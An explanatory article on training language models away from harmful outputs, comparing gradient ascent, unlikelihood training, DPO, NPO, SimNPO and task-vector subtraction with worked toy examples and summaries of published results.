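# Direct preference optimisation and inverted-gradient training as ways to discourage harmful outputs

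## What it means to train a model away from an output

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and a chatbot's reply is a random draw from that distribution. Some possible replies are ones the developer does not want the model to give, such as working instructions for a weapon or abuse of the user. Here, a *harmful response* is such a reply used as a negative example in training.

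Developers have two main ways of training a model against harmful responses. *Inverted-gradient training* runs the usual training procedure in reverse on harmful responses, so that the model becomes less likely to produce them. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one harmful, and raises the probability of the safe response relative to the harmful one. Both methods change the model's probability distribution over text, and much of what goes right or wrong with either follows from how changing the probability of some responses affects the probability of others.

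### How a model assigns a probability to a response

A model breaks text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands, and produces a reply one token at a time. At each position, the network computes a number called a *logit* for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can take any value, and the *softmax* function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

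pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ is its probability. A higher logit gives a higher probability, no probability reaches zero, and the probabilities add up to one. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. If a three-token reply has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the reply has probability 0.36. These products shrink fast, and a response of 200 tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of less than one in a billion. Researchers therefore work with *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of these numbers, which can be added instead of multiplied. A log-probability is zero for a certain response and falls without limit as the response becomes less likely,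 which matters a good deal when training pushes it down.

### A toy prompt with four responses

Real models have far too many possible responses to list, so suppose that a model has only four possible replies to a harmful request. Each reply is a single choice with its own logit, which training can change freely. Harmful A and harmful B might be the same dangerous instructions in two wordings. The third reply gives safe partial help by answering the legitimate part of the question and leaving out the rest. The fourth is a flat refusal. The logits below are the natural logarithms of 12, 4, 3 and 1. These numbers sum to 20, so the replies have probabilities 12/20, 4/20, 3/20 and 1/20. The last two columns are for a training step on the refusal.

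| Response | Logit | Probability | Gradient | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | 2.48 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Harmful B | 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Safe partial help | 1.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Refusal | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.17 |

The ordinary way to change these numbers is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains an existing model further on examples of good responses. The *loss* measures how badly the model predicts an example, and is usually the example's negative log-probability. The refusal's loss is about 3.0 at a probability of 0.05 and would be 0.69 at 0.5. The *gradient* of the loss lists how steeply the loss rises as each adjustable number in the model increases. Gradient descent moves every number a small step opposite to the gradient, which lowers the loss.

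For a softmax, the gradient with respect to each logit is the model's current probability minus the target, where the target is 1 for the example and 0 for everything else. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) builds its analysis of fine-tuning on this formula, which also gives the fourth column of the table. A step of size 1, much larger than a real one so that the effect is visible, raises the refusal's logit by 0.95 and lowers each of the others by its own probability.

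The probability of the refusal more than triples, as it should. But the probability of harmful B also rises, from 0.20 to 0.22, as does that of the partial help, even though the step lowered both logits. This happens because each output's probability is its exponential divided by the sum of all four. Harmful B's exponential shrank by 18 per cent, while the sum shrank by 25 per cent, mostly because harmful A fell so far.

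Because probabilities sum to one, any probability a harmful response loses must go to other responses. Which responses gain it depends on both the training objective and the model's starting distribution. Supervised fine-tuning specifies which responses should gain probability but not which should lose it, and inverted-gradient training does the reverse. DPO specifies one response to favour and one to disfavour, but its loss constrains only their relative probability.

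The toy prompt's four logits can change independently, but a real model computes all its logits from the same weights, so a training step on one response also changes the probabilities of others. Ren and Sutherland first show this on a classifier of handwritten digits, where training on an image of a 4 also raises the predicted probability of "4" for similar-looking images of other digits, especially 9s. In a language model, training on one answer slightly raises the probability of similar answers. Training on one prompt also affects responses to other prompts, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same analysis to models that refuse harmless requests.

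### Where the two methods came from

"Gradient-inverted training" is a descriptive term, not an established name, for methods that raise the loss on unwanted text. These include gradient ascent, unlikelihood training, negative preference optimisation (NPO, which is DPO's loss without the preferred response) and other unlearning methods. Gradient ascent is the simplest, using the same loss as supervised fine-tuning but flipping the sign of the update. DPO overlaps with these methods because it also lowers the likelihood of the harmful response in each pair, and Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, classes it as a method that involves gradient ascent.

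The practice predates today's chatbots. In *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, He and Glass (2019) worked with small recurrent dialogue models. They searched for inputs that made malicious replies such as "you are stupid" too probable, then lowered the log-probability of those replies. On a dataset of Ubuntu conversations, they found triggering inputs for 12.6% of a held-out list of malicious sentences before the training and 2% after it. Perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly a model predicts it, rose only from 59.5 to 60.4.

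Two of He and Glass's precautions address problems that still exist. In early experiments, they found that they had to mix in ordinary training examples to maintain the model's performance, a precursor to what later work calls a *retain loss*. They also noticed that common words in the malicious sentences, such as "you" and "are", sometimes lost probability in normal text, so they exempted those words from the negative update.

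Later in 2019, *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues) addressed a milder fault, repetition. When the language model always chose the most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Unlikelihood training adds a penalty to the normal loss for tokens selected as unwanted, and the penalty shrinks as the model assigns them lower probability.

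The next use was to protect privacy. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) applied gradient ascent to passages that models of up to 2.7 billion parameters had memorised from their training data. They counted a passage as forgotten, and could stop training on it, once the model reproduced it less well than it reproduced, on average, text it had never seen. In their larger models, general performance fell little or not at all, although forgetting many passages at once damaged it substantially.

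A year later, in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) applied gradient ascent to the harmful answers of large language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They argued for the method largely on economic grounds, since harmful examples can be collected cheaply from user reports and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad output), while good answers often need paid writers. They openly accepted that training only on negative examples gives a model no information about what a good answer looks like. As with the toy prompt, the training left open what would replace the harmful answers, and the models mostly responded to harmful prompts with whitespace or nonsense.

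*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO in the same year for a different purpose, as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, developers first train a separate model to score responses and then train the language model to score well. DPO needs no scoring model and trains the language model directly on preference pairs. Its first tests covered sentiment, summaries and dialogue, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO is a general method, and its use on pairs of safe and harmful responses came later.

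DPO needs a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before this training, normally the result of supervised fine-tuning. DPO scores each response by how far its log-probability has moved from the reference model's value.

log π(response | prompt) − log π_ref(response | prompt)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. In the toy step above, where the starting probabilities serve as the reference, the refusal moved by +1.24 and harmful A by −0.31. NPO uses the same quantity for harmful responses alone. By 2025 the two lines of work had partly merged. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lists gradient ascent, NPO and DPO as unlearning methods. In the DPO version, the preferred response is a refusal such as "I do not know the answer".

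### How to tell whether the training worked

A developer who has trained a model this way wants to know whether it still gives harmful responses, whether it now refuses harmless requests, and whether it has kept its general ability.

The usual measure for harmful responses is the *attack success rate*, the share of adversarial attempts that produce one. An attempt can be a plain harmful question or a jailbreak, which is a prompt that disguises or reframes the request to get round the model's training. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) use two public collections in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*. SORRY-Bench supplies harmful requests, which they pose both as single questions and through longer conversations, and HarmBench adds automated attacks. Yao and colleagues report a simpler *harmful rate*, the share of replies to harmful prompts that a moderation model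 flags. It was 47% for their smallest model before any unlearning. On the toy prompt, the harmful rate would be 80%. Both measures depend on who or what judges the replies, so rates from different papers are hard to compare.

*Over-refusal* is the refusal of harmless requests, often ones worded like harmful requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program. It is measured as the share of harmless test prompts that the model refuses. XSTest, the test set that Zhao, Cai and their co-authors use, contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

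To measure general ability, researchers mostly compare accuracy on standard tests before and after training. Common tests include MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions across many academic and professional subjects, and HellaSwag, where the model must pick the sensible continuation of a passage. Both only require a model to rank given options. A model could keep its score while the text it generates gets much worse, so a careful evaluation also examines free text. Jang and colleagues added four dialogue tasks to their nine classification benchmarks. Yao and colleagues measured the share of distinct tokens in the output. On harmful prompts, this share fell from 0.79 to 0.12 when they applied gradient ascent to their smallest model.

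None of these measures is very useful on its own. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, and so does a model that prints only spaces. A count of refusals may well miss the second model, because a blank reply is not a refusal.

Evidence suggests that training loss, though easy to record, is not a reliable measure of whether a model has stopped giving harmful answers. In one run on a model of 1.3 billion parameters, Yao and colleagues saw the loss on harmful examples pass 60 after about 200 batches of gradient ascent. That level looks like thorough forgetting, but the model kept giving harmful answers until about 1,000 batches. *Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison on small classifiers of handwritten digits. The researchers tuned several unlearning methods to the same loss on the digit to be forgotten,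 and the resulting classifiers still behaved very differently on that digit. Privacy research judges unlearning against a model retrained without the unwanted data. For this reference, the study used the original classifier, trained further on only the remaining data, and the unlearned classifiers differed from it too. Harmful responses have no such reference, because the examples may never have been in the training data.

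Digit classifiers are very different from chatbots, and Yao and colleagues did not establish why their loss was misleading. The toy prompt suggests one possible reason. A loss on harmful A measures only how likely harmful A is, so it can rise steadily while harmful B, which gives the same instructions in other words, gains some of the probability that A loses.

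## Inverting the gradient on harmful responses

Because training software minimises losses, researchers implement gradient ascent (GA) by minimising the usual loss with its sign flipped. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) gives the loss in this form.

L_GA = E[ log π(harmful response | prompt) ]

E stands for the average over the collected harmful examples. The loss contains no safe response, no ordinary text and no reference model.

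### One update on the toy prompt

In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient on each logit is the model's probability minus the target. Negating the loss negates this gradient, so a step of size η against a harmful response h changes the logits as follows.

Δz_h = −η(1 − p_h)  and  Δzⱼ = +η pⱼ

The harmful response's logit falls in proportion to one minus its probability, and every other logit rises in proportion to its own probability. On the toy prompt, a step of size 1 against harmful response A gives these numbers.

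| Response | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.46 |
| Harmful B | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.28 |
| Safe partial help | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.20 |
| Refusal | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.06 |

Harmful A loses 0.14 of the probability. More than half of that goes to harmful B, which gives the same instructions in different words, and only 0.01 goes to the refusal. Harmful B's gain is more than proportional to its starting probability because its logit also rises the most. The chance of a harmful reply to this prompt drops only from 80% to 74%.

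### Why the push does not fade

Supervised fine-tuning and gradient ascent both push a response's logit by one minus the response's probability, but in opposite directions. When fine-tuning raises a good response, the push shrinks as training succeeds, falling to 0.01 when the probability reaches 0.99, and the loss can never fall below zero. Gradient ascent pushes least when the model is almost certain to give the harmful response and most when it has almost stopped giving it. *CE-U* (2025), which proposes a different unlearning loss, treats this as a central weakness of gradient ascent.

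Repeated steps of size 1 on the toy prompt lower harmful A's logit by 0.40, 0.54, 0.72, 0.88 and 0.96. Those five steps bring its probability below 0.01, yet the sixth still lowers the logit by 0.99, and later steps lower it by almost the same amount. The loss has no lower bound, because a log-probability can fall without limit. After five steps, harmful B has a probability of 0.72. Ren and Sutherland call this concentration on the leading alternative the squeezing effect.

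One might reasonably want to stop training once the loss on a harmful response reaches about 10.8 per token. A model that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens has this loss, and its predictions contain no information about the text. Gradient ascent continues past this level without slowing down, a fault that NPO and similar losses aim to correct.

### How a real model collapses

In a real model, every token of the harmful response gets its own push, including the ordinary words, and each push acts through shared weights. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that the loss on a harmful response can rise either because the logits of its tokens fall or because those of other tokens rise. A change in the weights that makes one token, such as a space, more likely at every position would raise the loss on all the harmful examples at once, but it would also affect harmless prompts. This is probably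 how a constant push leads a model to output repeated characters, although none of these studies traces the process through the weights.

The outputs fit that account. Yao and colleagues ran gradient ascent alone on their smallest model, OPT-1.3B, for about 1,000 batches. The model then answered harmful questions with fragments of words run together. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it kept repeating "### Answer:". *Unlearners Can Lie* also reports that ascent-type training sharply narrows the model's distribution over the first token of a reply. A collapsed model therefore assigns high probability to tokens that carry no information, unlike a model that is merely ignorant.

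Gradient ascent can make a model collapse quickly, even a newer one. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Chains*, used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to forget 523 facts. After one pass over the data, about 17 updates, the model's accuracy on those facts had fallen from 99.2% to 12.1%. Its accuracy on facts they wanted to keep had fallen almost as much, from 98.9% to 12.4%. Models trained with DPO or NPO also collapsed when the researchers trained on the unwanted facts alone. Adding a retain loss to gradient ascent brought accuracy on the kept facts back to 92.5%, but accuracy on the unwanted ones was then 66.8%. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, also saw general ability collapse within tens of steps of gradient ascent.

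A retain loss does not always prevent the damage. *Unlearners Can Lie* tests GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with a retain loss, on a 7-billion-parameter model trained to forget hazardous biology. The model's MMLU score fell from 58.5 to 42.6, still well above the 25 expected from guessing, but its score for following instructions fell from 99% to zero. A second model, with 8 billion parameters, still scored about 90% on following instructions after the same method was applied.

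### The case for using harmful examples alone

Yao and colleagues had seen this collapse and still made the first full case for gradient ascent against harmful responses. They cite the low cost of harmful examples, and they also argue that one harmful answer can destroy a user's trust, which hundreds of good answers may not restore. They conclude that a developer with little money should stop the harmful answers first, even if nonsense replaces them.

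Yao and colleagues also argue that gradient ascent is more direct than reinforcement learning from human feedback. Suppose someone asks an untrained model how to hurt people, and the likely next words are "Gun", "Poison" and "Fire". Reinforcement learning needs many rounds to make helpful words more likely than these, whereas gradient ascent immediately makes the harmful ones less likely. Yao and colleagues call gradient ascent "almost guaranteed" to prevent harmful answers. The argument seems to have a gap, because training against "Gun" alone would shift most of its probability to "Poison". Negative examples are enough only if they cover the likely harmful answers, or if the effect spreads to similar answers through the shared weights.

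Developers can automate much of the search for examples of harmful responses, because an unaligned model produces them readily. The examples do not have to come from the outputs or training data of the model being trained, because the aim is to remove a general kind of behaviour.

Their method does not rely on gradient ascent by itself. Each update combines three losses with adjustable weights.

θ ← θ − ε₁∇L_harmful − ε₂∇L_random − ε₃∇L_normal

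The first loss is gradient ascent, applied to the tokens of the response but not the prompt. The second is ordinary training on mismatched answers, which pairs a harmful question with the reply to an unrelated harmless question. The third is a retain loss based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It penalises the model for departing from the original model's next-token probabilities on ordinary questions. Yao and colleagues found that this loss protected normal answers better than plain fine-tuning on ordinary data.

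The random answers keep training the model on grammatical sentences and help where gradient ascent is weak. A small ascent step raises the loss on a harmful response by roughly the step size times the squared length of the gradient. If the model is nearly certain of the response, that gradient is close to zero and its square is smaller still. The random answer adds a second gradient, which can raise the loss further, but only when it points away from the first.

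The researchers used question-and-answer pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset, as harmful examples, and TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, for ordinary ones. They trained each model for 1,000 batches of one or two examples and tested it on 200 harmful questions not used in training. Each cell below gives the harmful rate, then the share of distinct tokens in the output.

| Model | Before | Gradient ascent and KL | With random answers added |
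|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 53%, 0.80 | 3%, 0.10 | 7%, 0.82 |
| OPT-2.7B | 52.5%, 0.81 | 4%, 0.27 | 4%, 0.22 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.5%, 0.36 | 1%, 0.96 | 3%, 0.17 |

Harmful answers almost disappeared, and the retain loss kept the quality of normal answers fairly close to its original level. For Llama 2 without random answers, this required weighting the KL term 20 times as heavily as gradient ascent. Llama 2's high share of distinct tokens doesn't show that its text was sensible, since varied gibberish also scores well.

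Yao and colleagues conclude from the results on unseen questions that the models had forgotten the concept of harmful behaviour. These results also fit a weaker explanation, in which the models learned to recognise a type of question and print nonsense in reply. The paper gives some support to this explanation, because the models could use format alone to decide how to respond when the ordinary data had a different format from the harmful data.

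The comparison with reinforcement learning covers only OPT-1.3B, with mostly default settings. Gradient ascent took about 2% of the computing time that reinforcement learning did on a single graphics processor. Its harmful rate on unseen questions was 3%, against 7.5% for reinforcement learning and 38% for supervised fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues describe this as better alignment, but the gradient-ascent model mostly printed blanks, while the reinforcement-learning model wrote normal, varied text. With random answers added, gradient ascent's harmful rate was 7%, which is lower than reinforcement learning's by only one answer in 200. The experiment supports the narrower claim that gradient ascent can stop harmful answers with very little computing time.

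They also tried replacing the random answers with one fixed sentence, "I can't assist it." The harmful rate on unseen questions was again 3%, and the share of distinct tokens stayed above 0.8. This weakens the argument from cost, because a developer can reuse one flat refusal for every prompt for free, although helpful safe answers may need paid writers.

### Subtracting a toxic weight change

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, used harmful examples without gradient ascent. They first fine-tuned a copy of the model on toxic text in the ordinary way to make it more toxic. They then subtracted the original model's weights from the copy's to get what they call a task vector, and moved the original's weights in the opposite direction to that vector.

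θ_new = θ_original − λ(θ_toxic − θ_original)

The number λ scales the weight change. The researchers chose it on held-out data, and they could try several values without more training. Every training step is ordinary gradient descent, which slows down as the copy learns the toxic text, so the weight change is moderate in size.

They tested this on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, with toxic comments from a public dataset. They used a classifier to judge 1,000 outputs from each version and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text to check general ability.

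| Version of the model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | above 10¹⁰ |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Toxic weight change subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |

Subtraction cut toxic outputs to a sixth and raised perplexity only slightly. A random weight change of the same size had no effect, so the direction of the change matters. Gradient ascent removed all toxic outputs, but only by destroying the model's ability to predict text. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia was far above the roughly 50,000 it would have had by guessing evenly among GPT-2's tokens. Its average toxicity score rose from 0.06 to 0.45 even though the classifier counted none of its outputs as toxic, perhaps because gibberish gets a middling score.

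The comparison puts gradient ascent at a disadvantage. In parallel experiments on image classifiers, for which the paper gives the settings, gradient ascent used the same settings as normal fine-tuning, including its 2,000 steps. For subtraction, Ilharco and colleagues picked the largest λ that kept 95% of the accuracy on a control task. Gradient ascent would probably have done much less damage with a stopping rule like Jang and colleagues', or with the KL term. The experiment is good evidence that uncontrolled ascent collapses, but it does not show whether subtraction is better than ascent with such controls.

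Perplexity may also understate how much subtraction harms a model. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that subtracting a whole toxic task vector lowers performance on general knowledge and reasoning. The paper instead subtracts only the part of the vector that other tasks do not share, which reduced toxicity on one benchmark by 47% while maintaining overall performance. The survey by Li and colleagues rates both task vectors and gradient ascent as "low" on preserving a model's usefulness.

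*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) offers a partial explanation. It proves, for a simplified model and simple classification tasks, that subtraction can remove one task and keep another when the two are unrelated or contradictory. An abusive tone may come close to meeting that condition, but dangerous technical instructions probably do not, because harmless answers about chemistry or programming draw on much of the same knowledge.

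## Losses that limit the inverted gradient

Gradient ascent pushes hardest on a harmful response that the model has almost stopped giving. Most fixes keep the direction of this push but change its size by multiplying the gradient of the log-probability by a weight w.

update = −η · w · ∇ log π(harmful response | prompt)

In gradient ascent, the weight w is always 1. A better loss shrinks w towards zero as the model becomes less likely to produce the response. The other common fix is to add a second loss on ordinary data, which doesn't change w, and many methods use both.

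### Unlikelihood training

Welleck and colleagues penalise an unwanted token through the probability that the model gives to everything else.

L_UL = −log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability of the unwanted token. The loss is 0.92 when p is 0.6 and 0.01 when p is 0.01, and it cannot fall below zero. Differentiating it gives w = p/(1 − p). In a softmax, the unwanted token's logit then falls by ηp, whereas gradient ascent would lower it by η(1 − p). On the toy prompt, a step of size 1 against harmful A lowers its logit by 0.60 instead of 0.40 and reduces its probability to 0.39. Once harmful A has a probability of 0.01, a step of the same size lowers its logit by only 0.01.

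A loss can also penalise the probability p itself, which is the exponential of the log-probability. This gives w = p and a push of p(1 − p), which fades as p approaches 0 but also as p approaches 1. A model with a 99% probability of giving a harmful response would barely change.

Welleck and colleagues used the unlikelihood loss against repetition. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied it to whole replies that contradict something in the conversation. They trained normally on coherent replies and applied the unlikelihood loss to every token of the contradictory ones, and they report more consistent dialogue. The two sets of replies do not need to share prompts, so a developer could use the same method with a file of harmful responses and a file of unrelated ordinary conversations.

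Penalising every token in a bad reply with unlikelihood has the awkward side effect of pushing hardest on the most predictable tokens, which are often common words or the endings of words. The push on each token equals its probability, so a token with a probability of 0.99 gets a push of 0.99, compared with only 0.01 from gradient ascent.

In *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out that unlikelihood training raises the logits of all tokens outside the unwanted set, whether or not they make sense in context. Gradient ascent does this too. Ordinary training on the correct token offsets the effect. Welleck and colleagues calculate that, when the two losses have equal weights, the logits of irrelevant tokens rise only while the unwanted token has more than half the probability.

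The other fault appears when there are several unwanted tokens, because the loss on one can raise the probability of another. Suppose a developer penalises both harmful replies on the toy prompt. The loss on harmful B lowers its logit by 0.20, but the loss on harmful A raises it by 0.30, so harmful B's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.26. The net effect on harmful B reverses once harmful A's probability falls below one half.

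Jiang and colleagues propose a contrastive loss, which raises good tokens and lowers bad ones in the same step.

L_CT = log(1 + Σ exp(z_bad − z_good))

The sum runs over the unwanted tokens. The logits of irrelevant tokens do not appear in the formula, so the loss does not push them. Jiang and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 small. When the model always chose the most probable token, 51% of the four-token sequences in its continuations were repeats. Token-level unlikelihood reduced this to 34% and the contrastive loss to 0.8%, close to the 1.1% in human text. They describe the increase in perplexity as minor, which is true for passages of 512 tokens (18.0 before, 18.7 after), but for passages of 50 tokens it rose from 26 to 64.

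They also had to train the sequence-level version of unlikelihood at a tenth of the learning rate, because the model produced strings of repeated words at the higher rate. Evidently, a loss with a lower bound can still ruin a model's text if the steps are too large.

### A second loss on ordinary data

A retain loss adds a term for text that the model should go on producing.

L = L_harmful + λ · L_retain

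The simplest loss for limiting the inverted gradient is the usual prediction loss on ordinary responses. Another option is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model on ordinary prompts. The KL term has no gradient at the start, when the two models are identical, and resists changes only as the trained model drifts from the reference. The prediction loss affects training from the first step, and it can teach the model new things about the ordinary data as well as preserve what it knew.

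Neither version reduces the push on the harmful response. With gradient ascent, that push stays nearly constant while the opposing pull covers only the chosen data, so the model can keep deteriorating wherever that data doesn't protect it. This may be why a retain loss rescued only some of the models in earlier experiments. The developer also has to find a good λ.

### Negative preference optimisation

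*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) removes the preferred response from the DPO loss. The remaining loss depends only on R, the change in the harmful response's log-probability from the reference model, and its gradient shrinks as that response becomes less likely.

L_NPO = (2/β) E[ log(1 + exp(βR)) ]

The positive number β controls how quickly the push fades. The derivative of the loss with respect to R is 2exp(βR)/(1 + exp(βR)). Here exp(βR) equals (π/π_ref)^β, where π is the response's current probability and π_ref is its probability under the reference model. Because the reference model is frozen, the gradient of R equals the gradient of log π, which is the gradient that gradient ascent uses. The derivative is therefore the weight that the loss puts on that gradient.

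w = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

At the start of training, π equals π_ref and the weight is 1, so the first step of NPO is the same as a step of gradient ascent. The weight then falls towards zero as the response loses probability. If the response becomes more likely, the weight rises, but never above 2.

When β is close to zero, both powers are close to 1, and the weight stays near 1 however the response's probability changes. NPO then becomes gradient ascent. The loss approaches R plus (2/β) log 2. The second term is large, but it does not depend on the model, so it has no effect on training.

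The weight shrinks much faster with a larger β as a response loses probability. Suppose a response has lost 20 nats (units of natural log-probability), making it about 485 million times less likely than before. At β = 0.1, exp(βR) is exp(−2), or 0.135, and the weight is about 0.24, so the response still gets about a quarter of the full push. At β = 0.5, exp(βR) is exp(−10), and the weight is only about 0.00009.

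On the toy prompt with β = 1, five NPO steps of size 1 lower harmful A's logit by 0.40, 0.47, 0.47, 0.38 and 0.28, whereas under gradient ascent the reductions grew towards 1. But NPO changes only the size of each update, and most of the probability that harmful A loses still goes to the most likely alternative. After the five steps, harmful A's probability is 0.08 and harmful B's has risen from 0.20 to 0.57. NPO has no term for the response that should replace harmful A, but a developer can add one by combining NPO with refusal training.

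### Linear and logarithmic divergence

Zhang and colleagues prove how much the fading weight slows a model's drift in a simple setting, logistic regression with two labels. The model computes the probability of label 1 as 1/(1 + exp(−⟨x, θ⟩)), where x is the input and θ the weights. It starts from some trained θ and takes plain gradient descent steps on either loss to forget n examples. The theorem requires at least as many weights as examples, inputs of bounded length, and inputs that are almost at right angles to one another. It measures drift as how far the model's logits on the forgotten examples have moved from their starting values.

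After t steps, this distance lies between two constant multiples of t under gradient ascent and between two constant multiples of log t under NPO. A single example shows why. Once the label is improbable, gradient ascent lowers its logit b by about the same amount each step, so b falls linearly. NPO lowers b by an amount proportional to exp(βb), so b falls more slowly as it decreases.

db/dt = −c · exp(βb), which gives b(t) = −(1/β) log(1 + βct)

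Here b starts at zero and c is a constant. If a full-strength push lowers a response's log-probability by one nat per step, gradient ascent lowers it by 1,000 nats in 1,000 steps, while NPO with β = 0.1 lowers it by roughly 53. After 10,000 steps, the reductions are 10,000 and roughly 76 nats.

NPO therefore still diverges. Its loss has a lower bound of zero but reaches it only when the response has zero probability, so training never quite stops lowering that probability. Zhang and colleagues think some divergence is probably unavoidable in unlearning and that its speed is what matters.

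The theorem assumes inputs at right angles, which hardly interfere with each other, whereas gradient ascent damages a language model because harmful and harmless text share the same weights. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, but language models usually train with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. If the gradient from every harmful response shrinks by half, AdamW largely cancels the change. In practice, the weight NPO gives each harmful response probably matters most for the balance among harmful responses, and between them and the retain loss.

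Zhang and colleagues also ran a small experiment with interference, using 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to keep. Within 1,200 steps, every method except training on random labels came close to a properly retrained model on the examples to forget. On the examples to keep, gradient ascent then kept moving away from the retrained model, even with a retain loss. NPO and DPO with a retain loss drifted slowly and levelled off.

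### SimNPO, without the reference model

NPO adds up the change in log-probability over the whole response, so its weight depends on length. A drop of 20 nats makes the typical token seven times less likely in a 10-token reply, but only about 10% less likely in a 200-token reply. In the longer reply, a token that started at 0.90 is then at 0.81, still by far the most probable option. At β = 0.5, NPO's weight on that reply is almost zero, although the model would still produce it if it always chose the most probable token.

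SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, removes the reference model and averages over the tokens.

L_SimNPO = (2/β) E[ log(1 + exp((β/|y|) log π(y | prompt) + γ)) ]

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the harmful response y, and γ is an optional margin, often set to zero. If γ is zero and q is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, the weight is as follows.

w = (1/|y|) · 2q^β / (1 + q^β)

The factor 1/|y| only averages the gradient over the tokens. The rest depends on how likely the response is now, not on how far its probability has fallen. For the 200-token reply with β = 2.5, the fraction goes from 0.87 to 0.75 as the token probabilities go from 0.90 to 0.81, so training continues at three-quarters of full strength. When q is 0.1, the fraction is 0.006.

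The developer also doesn't have to run a second model, but the loss then ignores the probabilities the model started with. From the first step, training does little to lower the probability of a response that was already rare. This is sensible when the aim is to discourage harmful responses, but less so when the aim is to match a model that was never trained on the text.

The table gives the push on harmful A's logit for each loss, with the reference probability at 0.60.

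| Loss | Push at probability 0.60 | Push at probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Penalty on the probability itself | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| NPO, β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| SimNPO, β = 1 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

At β = 0.1, a common setting, NPO's gradient barely fades on the toy prompt. When the response's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.01, its log-probability drops by only about 4 nats, and at this β the gradient fades over tens of nats. Real responses have many tokens, so their log-probabilities easily drop that far.

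### The TOFU comparison

Zhang and colleagues' main test was TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, a public benchmark from early 2024. It contains 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 questions and answers that GPT-4 wrote, so no model could have been trained on them before. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all 200 authors and then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1, 5 or 10 per cent). For comparison, they trained another copy only on the authors to be kept. Each unlearning run made ten passes over the data, and they averaged the results over five runs.

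TOFU scores *forget quality* by how closely the unlearned model resembles the copy trained without the forgotten authors. For each question about those authors, it divides the average probability of five wrong answers by the probability of a correct one, after adjusting for length. A statistical test then compares the two models' sets of ratios. Zhang and colleagues count a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, which is a fairly lenient standard because it means only that the test did not detect a difference between the models. *Model utility* combines nine scores on the kept authors, real authors and general facts.

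The experiments compared NPO with gradient ascent, using each either alone, with a retain loss, or with a KL term. They also tested DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer, supervised training on "I don't know", and KTO, a preference method that works with unpaired examples.

| Share forgotten | Methods with forget quality above 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1% | All three forms of NPO, and some of the other methods |
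| 5% | Only forms of NPO |
| 10% | No method outside the NPO family; NPO with a retain loss was the only one that also kept most of its utility |
| 20% and 30% | Only NPO with a retain loss |
| 50% | None at equal weights; NPO with a retain loss of weight 5 |
| 90% | NPO with a retain loss of weight 12 |

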